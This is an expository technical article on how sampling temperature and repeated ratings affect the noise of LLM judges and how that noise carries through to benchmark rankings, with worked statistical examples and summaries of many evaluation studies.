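# Sampling temperature and repeated ratings in LLM judges: carrying rater noise through to benchmark rankings

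## How a judge's rating becomes a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the models' answers. Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Such a program can't grade a travel article or a piece of advice, so many benchmarks use a judge, a language model that rates or compares other models' answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* says that judges are used because human grading is slow and expensive and the number of evaluations keeps growing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the method, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

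A judge may give different ratings when it rates the same answer twice. Researchers call this variation rater noise. It enters the evaluation only at the rating step, but every later step, including the final ranking, depends on those ratings.

### From one item to a ranking

MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built for their study, has 80 two-turn questions, or items, ten in each of eight categories. In one item, the model must write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. After a candidate model (one that the benchmark ranks) answers an item, a program pastes the item and the answer into the judge instructions, a fixed template. Under these instructions, the judge must be impartial, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and finish with a rating from 1 to 10 in double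 square brackets. The program then extracts the rating from the brackets.

Even this last step can fail. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked judges for free-text verdicts and could not extract one from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies. In later runs, Ayyagari required the judges to reply in a fixed structure.

The benchmark averages a judge's ratings over turns and items to give each model a score, then ranks the models by score. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) ran MT-Bench on five candidate models. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the ranking was GPT-5.2 itself (8.67), Gemini 3 Flash (8.20), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (7.91), Llama 3.3 70B (6.90) and Qwen 2.5 7B (6.09).

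An extra point on one turn of one item raises such a score by 1/160, or about 0.006, so noise in a single rating hardly matters. The effect on rankings depends on whether the errors in all 160 ratings cancel or tend in the same direction, and on how the remaining error compares with the gaps between models. Zhu and colleagues note that competing models on current leaderboards often score less than half a point apart.

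### Absolute scores and pairwise verdicts

An MT-Bench rating is an absolute score, which means the judge sees one answer and places it on a scale. In the other common format, the pairwise verdict, the judge sees two answers to the same item and declares one better or a tie. Comparing every candidate with every other soon requires many comparisons, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Two widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 with 805 items and Arena-Hard with 500, avoid this by comparing each candidate's answers with those of one fixed reference model. The candidate's score is its win rate, roughly the share of comparisons it wins.

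Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. But pairwise judges favour answers in certain positions. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. They therefore called the judge twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed. These two calls do not repeat one rating, because the judge reads a different text each time.

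A finer scale adds less information than its number of steps suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges use five formats to score 15,406 candidate texts for a training set. A scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's absolute scores took only about twenty distinct values, and 67% of response pairs tied. Asking the judge explicitly to compare two responses almost always produced a preference. Coarse scales matter for rater noise because rounding either hides a slight change in how the judge leans or turns it into a jump of a whole step.

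### Temperature

Rater noise comes largely from the way language models write. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit and written z_i for token i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula leaves the logits unchanged, and the software draws the next token from the model's own distribution. A lower T sharpens the distribution and a higher T flattens it. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

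*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose a judge assigns these logits to the ratings 8, 7, 9 and 6, in that order. At T = 1 it gives an 8 with probability 0.637, a 7 with 0.202, a 9 with 0.142 and a 6 with 0.019. The probability of an 8 rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2. At T = 0 the rating is always 8. The logits are the same at all four settings, so temperature changes only the spread of the ratings, not the judge's underlying assessment of the answer.

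In practice, LLM judges usually write an explanation before the rating, as the MT-Bench instructions require. The logits for the rating then depend on every sampled word of that explanation. One run may begin by pointing out a factual error and end with a 6, while another run of the same judge begins with praise and ends with an 8. Rater noise therefore includes the randomness in sampling both the explanation and the final number.

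In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times each at three temperatures. As expected, the scores varied more at higher temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at T = 0, 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. Ayyagari also found variation at T = 0, where verdicts from judges served from a commercial cloud changed between identical runs. Users can't always choose T. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail if it sets the temperature. When users can choose, setting T = 0 hides the judge's uncertainty without removing it, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

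### Four things called "repeating the evaluation"

A team that reports having "run the evaluation five times" may have done any of several things, and the resulting spreads are not comparable.

Replicas are the narrowest kind of repetition, in which the same judge rates the same answer K times with the same instructions and settings. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini judged 200 instances per task ten times each in independent calls. Nothing differed between the calls, so the spread in the ratings is rater noise.

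In regeneration, the candidate model answers the same item again, and the judge rates the new answer. Zhu and colleagues collected ten answers per MT-Bench item from each candidate. A spread among the ratings of those ten answers reflects the candidate's inconsistency, because some of the answers really are better than others.

A researcher can also keep the answer fixed and reword the judge's instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". The two are equivalent, yet judges sometimes answer them differently. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers 12 datasets and six families of judges, takes its title from the way an evaluation's outcome can depend on which of several equivalent wordings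 someone happened to pick.

Finally, a different judge can rate the same answer. Some judges are consistently stricter than others, a tendency called severity. In the MT-Bench runs by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.02 when Qwen judged and 9.88 when it judged itself. A constant difference in severity would shift every candidate's score equally and not change the ranking, but the differences in these runs varied by candidate. Three different models reached first place across the five judges, and Qwen, last by consensus, tied for first under its own judgment.

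| Repetition | Held fixed | Variation it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | Answer, judge, instructions, settings | Rater noise |
| Regeneration | Item, candidate model, judge, instructions | Differences among a candidate's answers, plus rater noise |
| Reworded instructions | Answer, judge, settings | Sensitivity to wording, plus rater noise |
| Different judge | Answer, instructions | Severity and other differences between judges, plus rater noise |

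Every fresh rating adds rater noise, so the noise appears in every row. Isolating the effect of wording requires measuring that noise separately and allowing for it. Bellibatlu and colleagues did so by having the judge rate each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. They then subtracted the judge's agreement with itself under identical wording from its agreement across wordings. Messing tested every combination of 141 items, five wordings, three temperatures and three judges eight times, for a total of 50,760 calls.

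None of these repetitions shows how the ranking would look with other items. That uncertainty remains even if every rating is perfectly stable.

### Examiners, essays and the statistical terms

The same situation has long existed in education, where several examiners mark one essay and disagree. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits language models as markers of student essays. We can also use this comparison to introduce the statistical vocabulary.

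Suppose an examiner marks the same essay on five days, with no memory of the earlier marks, and gives 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The mean is 8. The variance, which measures the spread around the mean, is the sum of the squared distances from the mean divided by one less than the number of marks, here 2/4 = 0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.71. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean rather than of a single mark. For K independent marks, it is the standard deviation divided by √K. Here it is 0.71/√5, or about 0.32, and four times as many marks would halve it.

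If a stricter examiner marks the same essay five times and gives 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, the standard error is again 0.32, but the mean is two points lower than the first examiner's. Neither examiner could discover this gap by marking the essay again. *LLM Judges as Raters* describes the same problem in language models: "replication sharpens a biased estimate."

With marks from both examiners, a statistician can split the total variance into variance components, one for differences between the examiners and one for inconsistency within each examiner's marks. Zhu and colleagues split the variance in benchmark scores into components for items, regenerated answers, judges and a residual. They did not model replicas separately, so the residual combined rater noise with effects such as a judge's tendency to score one particular item low.

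The quality of the essay is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly and the marks are only evidence about it. On a benchmark, the latent variable is each candidate model's ability, often written θ (theta). A latent model is a statistical model of how such hidden variables produce the observed ratings. For example, *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) treats a score from 1 to 10 as a reading from a continuous hidden scale that nine cuts divide into ten intervals.

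A likelihood is the probability of the observed marks if the hidden quantity had a particular value. For example, suppose an examiner gives an essay its true mark with probability 0.6, and one point too many or one point too few with probability 0.2 each. If the essay receives 8, 8 and 7, the likelihood is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072 for a true mark of 8 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024 for a true mark of 7. Any other true mark has a likelihood of zero, because it would make at least one of the observed marks impossible.

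The posterior combines the likelihood with the prior, which is what one believed beforehand. If the prior treats all true marks as equally plausible, the posterior probability of 8 is 0.072/(0.072 + 0.024) = 0.75, and that of 7 is 0.25. The posterior is therefore a distribution over possible true marks, whereas an average would give only the single number 7.67. In a benchmark, a posterior over all candidates' abilities implies a posterior over their ranks, which in turn gives each candidate a rank interval, the range of places it could plausibly hold.

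The multiplication in this example assumes that each mark is an independent draw once the true mark is fixed. Three examiners who have never met might come close to satisfying this assumption, but one examiner marking three times might misread the same paragraph each time. A judge that produces replicas is in the same position as the single examiner.

Repeated ratings of the same answer are easy to collect, and the noise they reveal is sometimes too large to ignore. In *MÖVE*, the confidence intervals from ten repeated runs were about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. An analyst who wants to rank candidate models has to decide whether to average the K ratings of each answer and treat the mean as a single rating, pass each rating separately to a latent model, or use the judge calls for something other than repeated ratings.

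## Why judges are sampled at nonzero temperature

At T = 0, a judge gives the same item the same rating almost every time, so ten calls cost ten times as much as one and add very little information. Evaluators who want repeated ratings therefore raise the temperature, often to 1, and accept more noise in each rating.

Studies run judges at different temperatures, sometimes without deliberately choosing one. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, name 0.1 and 1.0 as the most common settings and call the convention "largely empirical rather than principled". *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) used T = 0 in most of its experiments to make them as repeatable as possible. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which measured how randomness changes models' refusals of harmful requests, ran one judge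 at T = 0 and left the other at its provider's default of 1.0.

### The likeliest rating and the mean rating

Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 5 and writes only the number. For answer A, it assigns probability 0.2 to a 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. For answer B, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40. At T = 0 both answers get a 4, the most likely rating (the mode) in both distributions, even though the probabilities favour B. At T = 1, B would get a 5 more often than A and a 3 much less often. The mean rating would be 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.10 for A and 4.35 for B.

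The single 4 also doesn't show how much probability the judge assigned to that rating. At T = 0, a judge that assigns 4 a probability of 0.99 produces the same output as one that assigns it 0.5.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much a judge's consistency varies between tasks. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task at T = 1.0. The flip rate, which is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about a third of the tasks and had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. A single verdict per task at T = 0 would not show these differences.

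Two features of the design probably raised the flip rates. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which averaged above 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. Yagubyan also randomized their order in each trial, so some flips come from a preference for one position. With these close pairs, a majority vote needed an average of 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability, and 15 on the least stable tasks.

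### Temperature changes the target as well as the noise

When the judge writes only a number, the temperature formula leads to a simple rule. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Here p_i is the probability of rating i at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares of A's probabilities are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.09, which add up to 0.38, so the new probabilities are 0.105, 0.658 and 0.237. The same calculation at other temperatures gives these values:

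| T | Mean of A | Mean of B | Gap | Variance of A | Variance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4.06 | 4.26 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 cuts the variance of A's ratings by a third, but it also slightly raises the mean they estimate, because squaring shrinks the probability of a 3 proportionally more than that of a 5. At still lower temperatures, the mean falls back to 4.

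The lower temperature also does not make the two answers easier to tell apart. The difference between one rating of B and one rating of A has a standard deviation of 0.90 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 0.5. The gap between their mean ratings shrinks along with the noise, so it is about 0.28 standard deviations at both temperatures.

Sampling at T = 1 reproduces the model's own distribution, but that doesn't make it the correct setting, because the distribution may be a poorly calibrated measure of the model's uncertainty. For a benchmark, the evaluator needs to rate every candidate's answers at the same temperature and report that temperature. Pooling ratings from T = 0.5 and T = 1 would mix measurements of two different quantities.

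### When the judge explains first

The power rule holds for one token at a time, so it predicts the distribution of ratings only if the text before the rating is always the same. Most judges write an explanation first, and that explanation can vary between samples.

Suppose that at T = 1 a judge has a 0.4 probability of beginning its explanation with criticism and a 0.6 probability of beginning with praise. After criticism it always gives a 3. After praise it gives a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.45. The ratings 3, 4 and 5 then have overall probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

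At T = 0.5 the share of 3s falls to 0.31, whereas the power rule applied to these three numbers predicts a rise to 0.47. The share falls because the lower temperature makes the judge more likely to open with praise. At T = 0 the judge always opens with praise and gives a 4, even though 3 is the most common rating at T = 1. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely rating.

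An analyst therefore can't use such a judge's ratings at one temperature to calculate how it would behave at another, and has to run it at the second temperature.

### Reading probabilities or drawing samples

Some models and services reveal the probabilities of the candidate tokens. An analyst can then compute the mean of a judge's distribution from one call by multiplying each possible rating by its probability and adding the results. Otherwise, the analyst has to draw several ratings and average them.

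G-Eval, a 2023 method for scoring generated text, is an early example of sampling. According to *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), G-Eval drew 20 samples from GPT-4 at T = 1 and combined the scores into one rating. The mean of 20 samples is still a rough estimate for a single answer. In the example with A and B, the true gap is 0.25, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of √((0.49 + 0.33)/20), or about 0.20.

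Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used token probabilities to compare the mean with the mode. Four judges, GPT-4o and three much smaller models, evaluated pairs of answers in which human annotators had identified the better one. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. On the RewardBench test set, when the judges scored each answer separately and without an explanation, using the mean instead of the mode raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

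Ties account for most of this difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, the mode tied 17% of the pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those tied pairs, the mean was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were similarly accurate. A finer scale did not help the mode, which still tied 20% of GPT-4o's pairs with 99 steps, whereas the mean, rounded to the nearest step, tied only 3%.

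Explanations change how token probabilities compare with samples. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote an explanation before its rating, the standard deviation of its distribution over ratings fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale normalized to run from 0 to 1. The explanation largely determines the rating that follows. But the experiment used only one greedily decoded explanation per answer, so the lower figure excludes variation between explanations.

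When Li, Sleem and colleagues had their judges write a new explanation each time, the verdicts were less consistent than verdicts without explanations. The two findings are compatible if the explanation moves the randomness from the final number into the text before it. Capturing all the rater noise of a judge that explains first therefore requires sampling whole replies, because the token probabilities of the final number show only part of it.

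Leaving out the explanation to get around this problem can make a judge much less accurate. When Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, chose directly between two MT-Bench answers, its accuracy using the mean fell from 75.4% with an explanation to 33.4% without one.

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared sampled ratings with greedy ones. Three judges labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles, in three sampled runs with identical settings and one greedy run. The scores below are balanced accuracies in per cent, which average a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

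| Judge | One run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off hurts performance, but their evidence is thin. A single greedy rating scored only 0.2 to 0.7 points below a single sampled one, always within one standard deviation between runs. Taking the majority vote of several sampled ratings brought a larger gain, of 1.2 to 2.5 points. Repeating a greedy rating can't produce this gain, because every repeat gives the same rating.

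### Giving a statistical model something to estimate

An analyst has to estimate rater noise before carrying it through to the ranking. Five replicas of 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4 have a variance of 0.5, which a latent model can use to set how much weight a single rating gets. Five greedy ratings of 4 have a variance of zero because the software picked the same tokens each time, which doesn't show that the judge measures quality without error.

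Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, describe deterministic settings as "fixed randomness". The output at T = 0 is still one of many the judge could have produced, and repeating the call does not reveal the others.

Judges that barely vary also fit poorly into some statistical models developed for human examiners. One example is the many-facet Rasch model, in which the probability of each score depends on the person's ability, the task's difficulty and the rater's severity. Because the model is probabilistic, it predicts some random scatter in the ratings. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on rating language learners' writing, warns that near-deterministic raters "overfit" such models, meaning that their ratings scatter less than the model predicts. Overfit can make the results look more reliable than they are.

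A higher temperature restores some scatter to the ratings but does not make the judge fairer. An evaluator who raises it until the fit statistics look normal has changed only the noise. Kishore points out that temperature does not affect the variance from differently worded instructions or different judge models.

### Measurements across temperatures

Several studies have run the same judges at different temperatures. Most found that single ratings became less repeatable as the temperature rose, while agreement with humans and the ranking of candidates changed much less.

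Li, Sleem and colleagues ran the largest study of repeated verdicts. Their two main judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B, each evaluated 500 questions ten times at each of six temperatures from 0.01 to 3. This was repeated in three formats, with and without explanations, for a total of 180,000 calls per judge. The table gives Qwen's results for pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the human choice, and consistency is the share of successive repeats that give the same verdict. Each cell shows the value without an explanation, then the value with one.

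| T | Agreement | Consistency | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.07 / 0.37 |

Agreement with humans hardly changes between T = 0.01 and T = 1. Evaluators have little reason to go as high as T = 3, where more than a third of the replies with explanations contain no usable verdict. Unusable replies count as disagreements, so formatting errors explain part of the lower agreement at that temperature.

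Separate scores were less stable than direct comparisons. When Gemma scored each answer on its own, without an explanation, the consistency of its verdicts fell from 0.98 at T = 0.01 to 0.87 at T = 1, while agreement barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.50. Even at the lowest temperature, T = 0.01, Qwen's consistency was only 0.83 when it scored answers to difficult exam questions with explanations. Li, Sleem and colleagues suggest that a majority vote over several high-temperature ratings may be more robust than one low-temperature rating. The majority votes in *Rating Roulette* support this idea, although that study did not compare different nonzero temperatures.

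Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found that temperature had little effect on agreement with humans. They compared two judges with the average of twelve human raters on 150 items, at T = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and falls if one set orders the items differently or is consistently higher. On a scale from 0 to 5, the correlations at the four temperatures were 0.760, 0.765, 0.741 and 0.744 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.810, 0.820, 0.788 and 0.782 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The choice of scale sometimes mattered more. At T = 0.7, Gemini's correlation was only 0.704 on a scale from 0 to 100. But the best scale varied with temperature, and at T = 1 Gemini did marginally better on the 100-point scale.

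*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on rankings. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 rated the answers of 32 candidate models to 100 writing tasks at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. At every temperature, the three judges ranked the candidates almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.986. However, the candidates were easy to rank because they ranged from models without instruction training, one of which averaged 1.22 out of 10, to a reasoning model that averaged 7.77.

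Agreement on individual answers was lower and did depend on temperature. In the study's comparison of two ways of writing the rating criteria, the average correlation between judges under the standard criteria was 0.699 at T = 0, 0.661 at T = 0.3 and 0.518 at T = 1. If independent noise makes up the same share of the variance in two judges' ratings, it multiplies their correlation by the share that is not noise. If rater noise alone caused the drop, and there was none at T = 0, it would make up about a quarter of the variance at T = 1, since 0.518/0.699 is 0.74. Song and colleagues collected only one rating per judge, answer and temperature, so their data can't confirm this estimate.

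The sycophancy study from the previous section, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, did collect repeated ratings, using 450 calls. Its scores varied much more at higher temperatures, but the rank correlation between an answer's mean score and its intended degree of flattery stayed at about 0.88.

This stability is weak evidence about benchmarks where competitors score close together. The 30 answers were split equally among three widely separated levels (dismissive, neutral and extremely flattering), and averaging five scores had already removed much of the noise. The median standard deviation at T = 0.5 was zero, so at least half of the answers received five identical scores. A minority of answers produced most of the noise, as with Yagubyan's flips.

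Temperature also has little influence on some systematic errors. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested two judges at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. They counted how often a judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and how often its preferences formed no coherent order, as when it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Neither measure changed much with temperature, so a judge that favours the first position still does so at T = 0.1.

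Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's results conflict with the general pattern. Three small judges chose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times at each of five temperatures. The study measured reliability with McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variance in a set of replicas comes from a common underlying judgment. For Gemma 1.1 7B on reading-comprehension questions, omega fell from 0.77 at T = 0.25 to 0.64 at T = 1, as expected. But for Llama 3 8B on reasoning questions it rose from 0.661 to 0.712, and on MT-Bench the values rose and fell without a clear trend. At T = 0 omega was 1 for every judge because all the outputs were identical.

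The measure probably explains part of the conflict. Omega is a ratio, so it can rise if the differences between questions grow faster than the noise. It also assumes numerical scores, but these verdicts were letters from A to E in an arbitrary order. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty counted all replies without a verdict as one category, which can make a judge that often fails to answer look reliable. The study is a good reason to distrust the value of 1 at T = 0, but weaker evidence that higher temperatures make judges more repeatable.

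### The case for T = 0

Greedy decoding uses one call per answer, which is cheaper than several, and lets another team reproduce the results more closely. It also avoids adding noise that the evaluator must average away. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay marking, found that much of the variance between replicas comes from temperature itself.

If the budget allows only one call per answer, a rating at T = 0 may be closer to the mean rating at T = 1 than a single draw at T = 1 would be. In the earlier example, the greedy rating of 4 misses A's mean by 0.10 and B's by 0.35. A single draw at T = 1 typically misses by 0.70 for A and 0.57 for B, the standard deviations of their ratings. Averaging three draws is enough to do slightly better than the greedy rating for B, but A would need about fifty draws.

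Over a whole benchmark, however, sampling noise largely averages out. Suppose two candidates answer 80 items and every pair of answers looks like A and B. At T = 0 the candidates tie on every item, and adding more items doesn't help. With one draw per answer at T = 1, the average gap is 0.25 and its standard error is 0.90/√80, or about 0.10, so the better candidate will probably come out ahead. Engineers use the same principle when they add noise to a signal before rounding it, a technique called dithering.

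Real items differ more than this, so greedy ratings will separate the candidates on some of them. Sampling helps most when the scale is coarse and the candidates are close. When candidates are far apart, as most were in the study by Song and colleagues, one greedy rating per answer may be enough to rank them.

### Why T = 0 does not guarantee identical ratings

The reproducibility argument for T = 0 is also limited in practice. Ayyagari found that judges on commercial servers can vary even at that setting. Yagubyan found that greedy decoding reduced inconsistency without eliminating it, and names batching, reduced numerical precision and floating-point arithmetic as possible causes.

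Floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models usually work with fewer digits and add up thousands of products to compute each logit.

The order of additions can change between identical requests because a provider's server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can affect how the chips divide up the sums. The same request may therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

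Expert routing is another source of variation in many large models. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A small rounding difference can change which experts process a token. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch, so other customers' requests can affect which experts are used.

These differences alter a greedy choice only when two tokens are almost equally likely. They won't reverse the order of logits of 2.5 and 1.35, but they may reverse 2.5001 and 2.5000. An explanation of several hundred tokens offers many chances for a near-tie, and one changed word can lead to a different explanation and rating.

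*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested judges of safety and found that some changed their preferred answer between runs at T = 0. It notes that this may be harmless, since a judge whose choice depends on such small disturbances must consider the two answers about equally safe. For these judges, it recommends averaging over repeated runs. But how often a judge's preference changes depends on the server as well as the judge, so this frequency is a poor substitute for the variance among replicas at a known nonzero temperature.

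Evaluators who run a judge on their own hardware can keep the batches constant and use software that always adds numbers in the same order, though this usually makes the judge slower. Customers of a hosted model generally can't do either.

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found residual variation in aisev, the open-source safety evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), in which a judge decides whether an answer passes or fails. The code set neither a temperature nor a random seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0 without warning. Items near the pass mark switched between pass and fail across identical runs, with up to about 50% disagreement on a single item over 20 runs.

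Setting T = 0 reduced the problem but did not remove it. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers under five sampling configurations. The verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when the judge could choose only the most likely token. Because the items were all borderline, this result does not estimate how often ordinary verdicts change. Tamba also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting. Evaluators who use such models as judges can't choose how much the ratings vary, but they can still measure the variation by requesting the same rating several times.

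## What averaging repeated ratings keeps and what it discards

Evaluators who collect several ratings of an answer usually combine them into one value, which later steps treat like a single rating. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored each answer three times from 0 to 100, and the mean became the final score. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), language models filled in a security survey ten times. The researchers kept the most frequent response to categorical questions and the median response to questions with an agreement scale.

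### Eight ratings per answer

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) measured how much averaging improves a judge's choices. It used RewardBench 2, a test set for judges in which each item has four answers, one known to be the best. The judge rated every answer from 1 to 10 at T = 1, and the answer with the highest mean rating counted as its choice. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for three OpenAI judges of decreasing size, and the cost of eight ratings from each relative to one rating from the largest judge.

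| Judge | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 8 | Cost at K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 5.0× |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | 74.8 | 79.2 | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | 65.4 | 71.4 | 0.4× |

Eight ratings cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged once for reading the item and the answer. For GPT-5.4, three ratings gave about two-thirds of the gain.

Much of this gain comes from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted a tie for first place as a wrong choice, and averaging cut GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% of items to 4.5%. The share of items where a wrong answer won outright must have risen, from 7.9% to 14.0%. If every tie had earned half a point, accuracy would have risen only from 81.9% to about 83.8%. Some ties may not have included the best answer, so half a point is generous, and a fair figure for the gain is between 2 and 10 points.

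The gain from averaging also depended on temperature. A single rating was 71% to 73% accurate at every setting from T = 0 to T = 1. Averaging eight ratings added 4.6 percentage points at T = 0, where the judge still varied slightly, and 9.8 points at T = 1. This is the same effect as dithering, in which noise added before rounding lets an average recover detail that rounding would otherwise remove.

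### Five epochs in GIM

The Grounded Integration Measure (GIM) is a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta. In one problem, a historian asks where a meeting mentioned in a letter dated 1955 took place. The letterhead contains a ZIP code, but ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery.

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested 53 configurations, nearly all of them a model at one level of reasoning effort. Each configuration normally answered every problem five times, in runs called epochs, and five judges each rated every answer once, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each combination of configuration, problem and judge, the researchers averaged the scores over the epochs. This turned more than a million ratings into 203,800 means. They then put the means on a logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitted a latent model:

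y_ijk = a_j(θ_i − b_j) + γ_k + ε_ijk

Here y_ijk is the transformed mean for configuration i on problem j from judge k, θ_i is the configuration's ability, and b_j is the problem's difficulty. The term a_j describes how sharply the problem separates strong configurations from weak ones, γ_k is the judge's leniency (the opposite of severity), and ε_ijk is the remaining error.

The typical spread in GIM was 0.097 across epochs, compared with 0.080 between judges. Because GIM generated new answers in each epoch and no judge rated the same answer twice, we can't tell how much of the 0.097 is rater noise and how much comes from differences between the answers.

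Averaging over epochs also discards information that could help separate rater noise from differences among the answers. All five judges rated the same answers, so if every judge's score drops in the third epoch, the third answer was probably worse. If only one judge's score drops, the cause is more likely rater noise or that judge's reading of the answer. For example, one judge might give 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, and another 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. If the second judge's 0.3 came in a different epoch, the two judges would no longer agree on which answer was worst, but their means would still be 0.8 and 0.7.

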